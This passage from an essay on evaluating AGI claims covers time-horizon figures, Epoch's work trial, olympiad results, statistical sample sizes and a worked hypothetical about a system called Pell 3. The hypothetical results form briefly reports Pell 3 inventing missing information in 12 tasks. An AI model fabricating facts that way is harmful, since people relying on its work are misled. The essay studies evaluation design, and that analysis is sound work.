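Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply that b is about 0.6. If the same value applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, the rest of its curve would look like this:

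| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 40 minutes |

The difference between the two thresholds is large, but it may not last long. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, with b unchanged, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours in about a year.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR's earlier test had few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long those would take people. The test gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's harder tasks should help, but I would still read "27 hours" as "a few days".

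METR's graph measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to do it. That works reasonably well among similar tasks, such as programming jobs, but much less well for comparing programming with design. A designer presumably doesn't spend 27 hours on a chart, but Fable 5.1 still failed at one. People often read too much into the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that those who share it tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

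METR found the same weakness when it tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Was Epoch's test fair?

The claim that no model passed any task needs a qualification. Hong and colleagues mention that Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for tracking progress, but it also partly explains why no model passed any of the tasks that remained. An estimate of the share of Epoch's work that AI can do would have to include the solved tasks.

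The trial also included few tasks. A model that could pass a quarter of such tasks would fail 11 in a row about 4% of the time (0.75^11). October's results therefore make it unlikely that any of those models could do much more than a quarter of the work on Epoch's list, but a model that could do a tenth of it might easily have failed every task.

Epoch is a single organisation, and a test based on other people's work ranks the models differently. The research firm SemiAnalysis built this benchmark, GDPx, from 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data partners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They chose fields where the best models are worth the most money, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Neither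 test represents the whole economy, and Fable's 17-point lead may not carry over to other employers.

Epoch found that models do better on benchmarks than on paid work, and this is probably true more generally. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of them to an acceptable standard, although it scored 57% on the profile of ten abilities described earlier. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the 1.7% is no guide to how well Fable 5.2 would do.

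Epoch's staff know the house style and have some interest in the result, since the trial tests whether AI can do their jobs. First Proof dealt with bias by hiding the systems' names from its referees. That would work less well at Epoch, where someone who had seen hundreds of its charts could probably guess which one came from a colleague. But I doubt bias explains the failures. A new designer would also have to learn the house style, and Epoch was willing to hand over chart-making once a model could do it.

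It is harder to know how a person would have done under the same rules. New employees ask questions, and their managers send back drafts with comments, whereas the models had one attempt and no help. Many good employees would score below 100% on a first draft. The fairest comparison would be with several new hires working under the same rules.

A single attempt with ordinary instructions also tests typical performance more than maximum performance. A company determined to automate a job would write detailed instructions and build a harness for it, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a harness can affect performance. Epoch's trial measures what a customer gets by handing over the task as they would to a new colleague, and better elicitation might well raise the scores.

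More computing power alone might not be enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

### Historic proofs and rejected charts

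On the day METR published its update, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It seems odd that models capable of this can't produce an acceptable short research report.

This is partly because a historic result needs to happen only once. Mathematicians were rightly impressed when OpenAI's internal model fully solved about 1 in 17 of the problems behind its October release, but an employee who completed that share of their assignments would soon lose their job.

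Models are also easier to train in mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

A proof can also succeed when nobody can follow it, as Alpöge's did. A short research report has to be clear as well as correct, and Epoch would send one back if its main finding appeared only on the last page.

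It also matters who picks the task. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to create "the most impressive thing I can share with people". It made a video in one attempt, and Mollick thought the result was at the level of a human expert. Mollick was literally asking for the model's best output, which let Fable choose something it was good at, whereas employers usually choose the task themselves.

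Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he says Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Epoch's results fit that description quite well.

Under OpenAI's definition, the results are evidence against calling any of the six models AGI, but they don't settle the matter. Epoch asked only for work at a computer, much of it about AI, which should suit a language model better than nursing or plumbing would. A model that can't do this work is unlikely to outperform people at most economically valuable work. But Epoch probably expects more of its staff than the average employer does, so a model could fail at Epoch's work and still outperform people in many less demanding office jobs.

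ARC Prize's definition requires evidence about learning, which a single attempt barely provides. Epoch's tests on the strategy game Slay the Spire have a similar limitation. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest difficulty, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Those players have practised a lot, so the figures don't show whether a person or a model learns the game faster.

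The house style is a more promising candidate for a skill that people learn more easily than AI does. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the style and still got it wrong, but nobody corrected its chart and asked for another. Epoch could give a model and a newly hired designer the same corrections over several weeks and count how many each needed before the charts were good enough to publish.

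## How to design and report a fair test of an AGI claim

First Proof and Epoch each solved part of the problem, but neither set out to decide whether a system is an AGI. A test that did could borrow many of their methods, and would go roughly in this order:

1. Agree on a definition of AGI and a pass mark before anyone runs the system, so that neither side can change them after seeing the results.
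2. Freeze the system and record its exact version, so that nobody credits it with what a later or unreleased version did.
3. Let the claimant submit its best outputs along with the attempt count, so that one lucky run in a thousand doesn't look like a habit.
4. Have independent evaluators draw sealed tasks at random from many fields, so that the claimant can't pick the ones its system does well.
5. Run those tasks in a standard harness and in the claimant's own, so that nobody mistakes a poor harness for a poor model, as readers might have done with Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on the same kind of games.
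6. Give the tasks to narrow programs and to people too, so that nobody mistakes trivial tasks for hard ones or impossible tasks for fair ones.
7. Have experts grade the answers without knowing who produced them, as First Proof's referees did, so that a system's reputation doesn't affect its marks.
8. Publish every attempt and let outsiders rerun the test, so that someone can catch mistakes and fraud.

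The best outputs show the most the system can do, which a random draw of sealed tasks would probably miss. If a system can do something extraordinary in one field out of 300, a draw of 30 fields will include that field only 10% of the time. Evaluators also prefer sealed tasks that somebody has already solved, because those are much easier to grade, whereas a best output may go beyond anything a person has done. But only the sealed tasks can show how broad and reliable the system is.

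### Sealing a task and deciding how much to explain

A task isn't sealed if the system learned the answer in training. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) borrows a remedy from forecasting: train a system only on material from before a certain date, then ask it for something people produced later. Hawkins's example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which needed no experiments, only a new combination of existing ideas. Outsiders can't run this test themselves because a developer would have to train a model specially for it, but they can get much the same protection by freezing the system first and testing it on work that people finish afterwards.

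The definition should also state how much direction the system gets. Hawkins illustrates this with an office job in which some of the rules conflict. In the hardest version, the prompt contains only an instruction to process the documents in the inbox according to the job manual. An easier version adds a warning about conflicts involving rules 7 and 42. The easiest also adds that some cases need more information and that others have to go to a manager. If a system passes only the easiest version, a person has done the hard part by finding the conflict. A company that calls its system "highly autonomous" should have to test it on the hardest version.

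### Why ten tasks are too few

GPT-6 Astra proved seven of the ten lemmas in First Proof's third batch. If those ten were a random draw from all such lemmas, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 35% to 93%. A system with a true rate of 35% would prove seven or more of ten only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would prove seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

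Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If a system fails a fraction f of all tasks, then

probability of no failures in n tasks = (1 − f)^n

A system that completes n tasks without failing could still have a failure rate of about 3/n, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing all n. The 3/n approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Number of tasks | True success rates compatible with a score of 70% | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
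|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% to 93% | 26% |
| 50 | 55% to 82% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 60% to 79% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 63% to 76% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.3% |

None of these figures means anything if the claimant picked the tasks, because then they aren't a random sample.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) found that systems tested on fewer than 100 ARC puzzles had a mean reported score of 65.6%, against 38.8% for those tested on 100 or more. Many of the widely cited scores above 80% came from fewer than ten puzzles. The survey attributes the difference to inflation from cherry-picked tasks and small samples.

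But the two groups contain different systems, so the comparison can't show that testing on fewer tasks raised anyone's score. A small random sample makes a score less precise but not higher on average, so something else must explain the gap. Researchers may have picked easier tasks, or published small tests only when they went well. The systems tested on few tasks may also have been better but too expensive to test on many. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $4,500 per puzzle at its highest setting, so a standard set of 400 would have cost $1.8 million. Running the same systems on both the small sets and the full one would show how much the choice of tasks matters.

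### What it means to match a human

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their models had each earned 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Students take the exam alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days.

Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, responded by imagining that the students' team leader could change the rules:

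- Time: the students get several days for each problem.
- Tools: they can use calculators, textbooks and internet search.
- Teamwork: all six work on the same problem and share their partial progress, while the leader steers them away from dead ends.
- Choice of submissions: each student writes a solution and the leader submits only the best. If none is good enough, the team quietly withdraws and nobody hears about it.

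The students would still write every solution, but Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules.

Choosing which solutions to submit could be enough by itself to win gold. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving any given problem. Gold that year required five solved problems, and the student working alone would solve a particular five about 0.2% of the time. If six such students work independently and their leader can recognise a correct proof, the team will solve each problem 88% of the time and all five 53% of the time.

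AI models often generate several solutions and then choose the strongest themselves, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains. That selection can count as part of the system, but then a student working alone is the wrong comparison. Tao's scenarios make it hard to say which humans the models matched in 2025. The results are still impressive, since most people couldn't solve an IMO problem even with a week and a library.

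Nobody outside the companies could say much about the conditions. The Sizzle, an Australian site, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used or whether people had helped. According to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, company representatives went round the closing party with laptops, asking the exam's markers to grade AI solutions on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from a confidential marking scheme and discussion among several markers. Another attendee argued in *IMO 2025* (2025) that someone outside the AI companies should set the conditions and make them public.

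The arrangements had improved by July 2026. *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu, which runs the app RedNote, said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers received the solutions for grading. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's model scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The comparison is much fairer than the previous year's, but the conditions Xiaohongshu described don't limit how much computing a company uses or how many proofs its system writes before submitting one.

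### An invented claim from start to finish

Suppose a company called Pellworth announces that its system, Pell 3, is AGI. Evaluators ask what the company means by AGI, and the two sides agree to define it as a system that can do at least 75% of professional tasks performed at a computer, to a standard that experienced people in the field accept, given only the instructions a new colleague would get.

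The testers start with a public list of 400 occupations, draw 200 by lottery, and ask one professional in each for a task from recent unpublished work. Each occupation counts equally. Pellworth knows the list but not the tasks, and it freezes Pell 3 before the draw.

They then set the pass mark. The result will support the claim if the whole 95% interval lies above 75%, which takes at least 163 passes out of 200. A score of 137 or lower would refute it, and anything in between would leave it unresolved. Pellworth sells Pell 3 with its own harness, so they agree to count the score in that harness and to publish the standard score too.

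Pellworth submits two best outputs, chosen from 1,200 runs. One is a timetable for a container port that cuts waiting times by 11%. The evaluators find that an ordinary scheduling program cuts them by 10%, which makes the result less impressive. The other is a memo identifying a conflict between two pension laws that specialists had missed. The logs show that nobody had told Pell 3 which laws to compare, and no search program finds the conflict. When the evaluators run the same prompt 20 more times, Pell 3 finds it three times. Pell 3 can evidently do original legal work, though not very often.

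Pell 3 passes 149 of the sealed tasks in its own harness and 121 in the standard one, while ordinary software passes 14. A second professional from each occupation does the same task with the usual software and a working day, and 178 of their answers pass. This confirms that the tasks were feasible and the graders weren't impossibly strict.

A score of 149 gives an interval of 68% to 80%, so the claim is unresolved. The standard score would have refuted it. If Pellworth and its critics hadn't agreed beforehand which score counted, each would now be quoting a different one.

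The evaluators publish this form:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pell 3 can do at least 75% of professional computer tasks to an accepted standard without help |
| System | Pell 3, frozen on 1 March, before the draw |
| Attempts | 200 sealed tasks, tried once in each harness; 40 of them tried nine more times in Pellworth's; 1,200 runs behind the two best outputs |
| Selection rule | Lottery for the sealed tasks; Pellworth's choice for the best outputs |
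| Human help | None on the sealed tasks; Pellworth's staff wrote the prompts for the best outputs |
| Settings | Web access and an eight-hour limit in both harnesses; Pellworth's also keeps the model's notes between steps |
| Cost | $20,000 for running Pell 3 and $240,000 for the people involved |
| Results | 149 passes in Pellworth's harness, 121 in the standard one, 178 for professionals, 14 for ordinary software |
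| Reliability | Of the 40 repeated tasks, 19 passed all ten times and 37 at least once |
| Failures | 51 in Pellworth's harness, including 12 where Pell 3 invented missing information instead of asking for it; no leaks of confidential data |
| Graders | Two professionals for each output and a third if they disagreed; hired by the evaluators and not told who produced the work |
| Verdict | Unresolved: the true rate is probably between 68% and 80%, and the claim requires 75% |

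AGMAI asked OpenAI for many of the same details about its proofs. The entry about leaks lists none in 200 tasks, but the leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so an office that gave 1,000 tasks a day to Pell 3 might have 15 leaks a day.

Pellworth can ask for another test with new tasks, but the form should then list both tests. A system with a true success rate of exactly 75% has just under a 2% chance of reaching 163 by luck. If Pellworth took the test ten times and published only its best score, that chance would be about 17%.

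### Secrecy, cost and training to the test

A company may not want outsiders running an unreleased model. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, found a reasonable compromise when it added a separate track for AI models in August 2026. Under the rules in IOAI (2026), each organisation could enter one internal model and run it on its own computers, but had to declare the model's tools, prompts and use of multiple agents. It was also expected to publish the cost and number of tokens. Staff could start a run and restart a crashed service but not correct an answer. The jury would rank internal models but give awards only to publicly available models, because the jury could reproduce their results.

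An AGI test could treat secret systems the same way and mark the verdict as unverified until outsiders can repeat the run. It shouldn't copy IOAI's plan to publish only each model's percentile rank, which shows relative standing but not how well any model did.

Sealed tasks stop being secret once they pass through a company's servers. Unless the company can prove that it keeps no data, evaluators should use each task to test only one version of a system and then publish the task.

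Most of the cost is paying people. In the Pellworth example, the professionals who supply the tasks receive $300 each, or $60,000 in total. The 200 who do the tasks each work five hours at $80 an hour, for another $80,000. Grading the 1,000 outputs costs $100,000, with two graders each spending half an hour on every output at $100 an hour. This is a lot for a university but not for a company that says it has built AGI. The company can fund the test, provided it pays in advance and has no say in who does the grading.

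Most claims won't need the full test. Evaluators can start with ten of the tasks and stop if the system passes three or fewer. A system with a true success rate of 75% would do this badly only about 0.4% of the time. Ten tasks are too few to support a claim like Pellworth's, but they can often refute it, and they would have been plenty for Nigel.

Companies will train for any test that matters to them. Vahdati and colleagues found that the average system scored 10.8 points lower on ARC Prize's less public tasks than on the fully public ones, though some of that drop may be because those tasks were harder. Pellworth could still train Pell 3 on all 400 occupations, but Pellworth's definition, like OpenAI's, allows that. Testing against ARC Prize's definition would require different tasks. For example, evaluators could invent a bookkeeping system with unfamiliar rules and measure how much practice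 Pell 3 and a group of people each need to learn it.

### Judging the definition as well as the system

People who reject Pellworth's definition won't accept the verdict, and no test can satisfy everyone while they disagree about what AGI is. The verdict can still settle whether Pell 3 is AGI by Pellworth's definition. The framework that Aguilera Briones published in June 2026 helps to answer the separate question of whether that definition is sensible, by scoring it.

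The framework rates a definition as high, partial or low on each of five criteria. It doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide where definitions differ. In the table, the ratings for OpenAI's charter and for Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition come from Aguilera Briones. The last column gives ratings for Pellworth's definition under the same rules.

| Requirement for a high rating | OpenAI's charter | Chollet | Pellworth |
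|---|---|---|---|
| Others can reproduce the test | Partial | High | High |
| Requires breadth fixed in advance, or transfer to unfamiliar conditions | Partial | High | High |
| States whether the system must act on its own | Partial | Partial | High |
| Specifies the standard or the people for comparison | Partial | High | High |
| Keeps old results comparable after a revision | Partial | Partial | Partial |

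Pellworth gets only a partial rating on the last criterion because its list of occupations will change, and nobody has decided how to compare results from the old and new lists.

These ratings measure how clear a definition is, not whether it sets a high enough standard. Someone could define AGI as any system that passes one easy exam in each of ten subjects without help, and that definition could score well on all five criteria. The framework also gives no guidance on sample sizes, harnesses or grading, so it can't replace a test. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether different evaluators would give the same ratings.

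Its most useful addition is an audit of who controls the definition, covering who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows why this matters, because some of Microsoft's rights were due to last only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI reportedly decided for itself whether it had done so. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they made payments under the agreement independent of technological milestones.

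The audit would record that Pellworth helped to write its own definition and would profit from a pass. It would also show that the eight steps above leave open who hears an appeal if Pellworth thinks the graders were wrong, and who may change the list of occupations before the next test.
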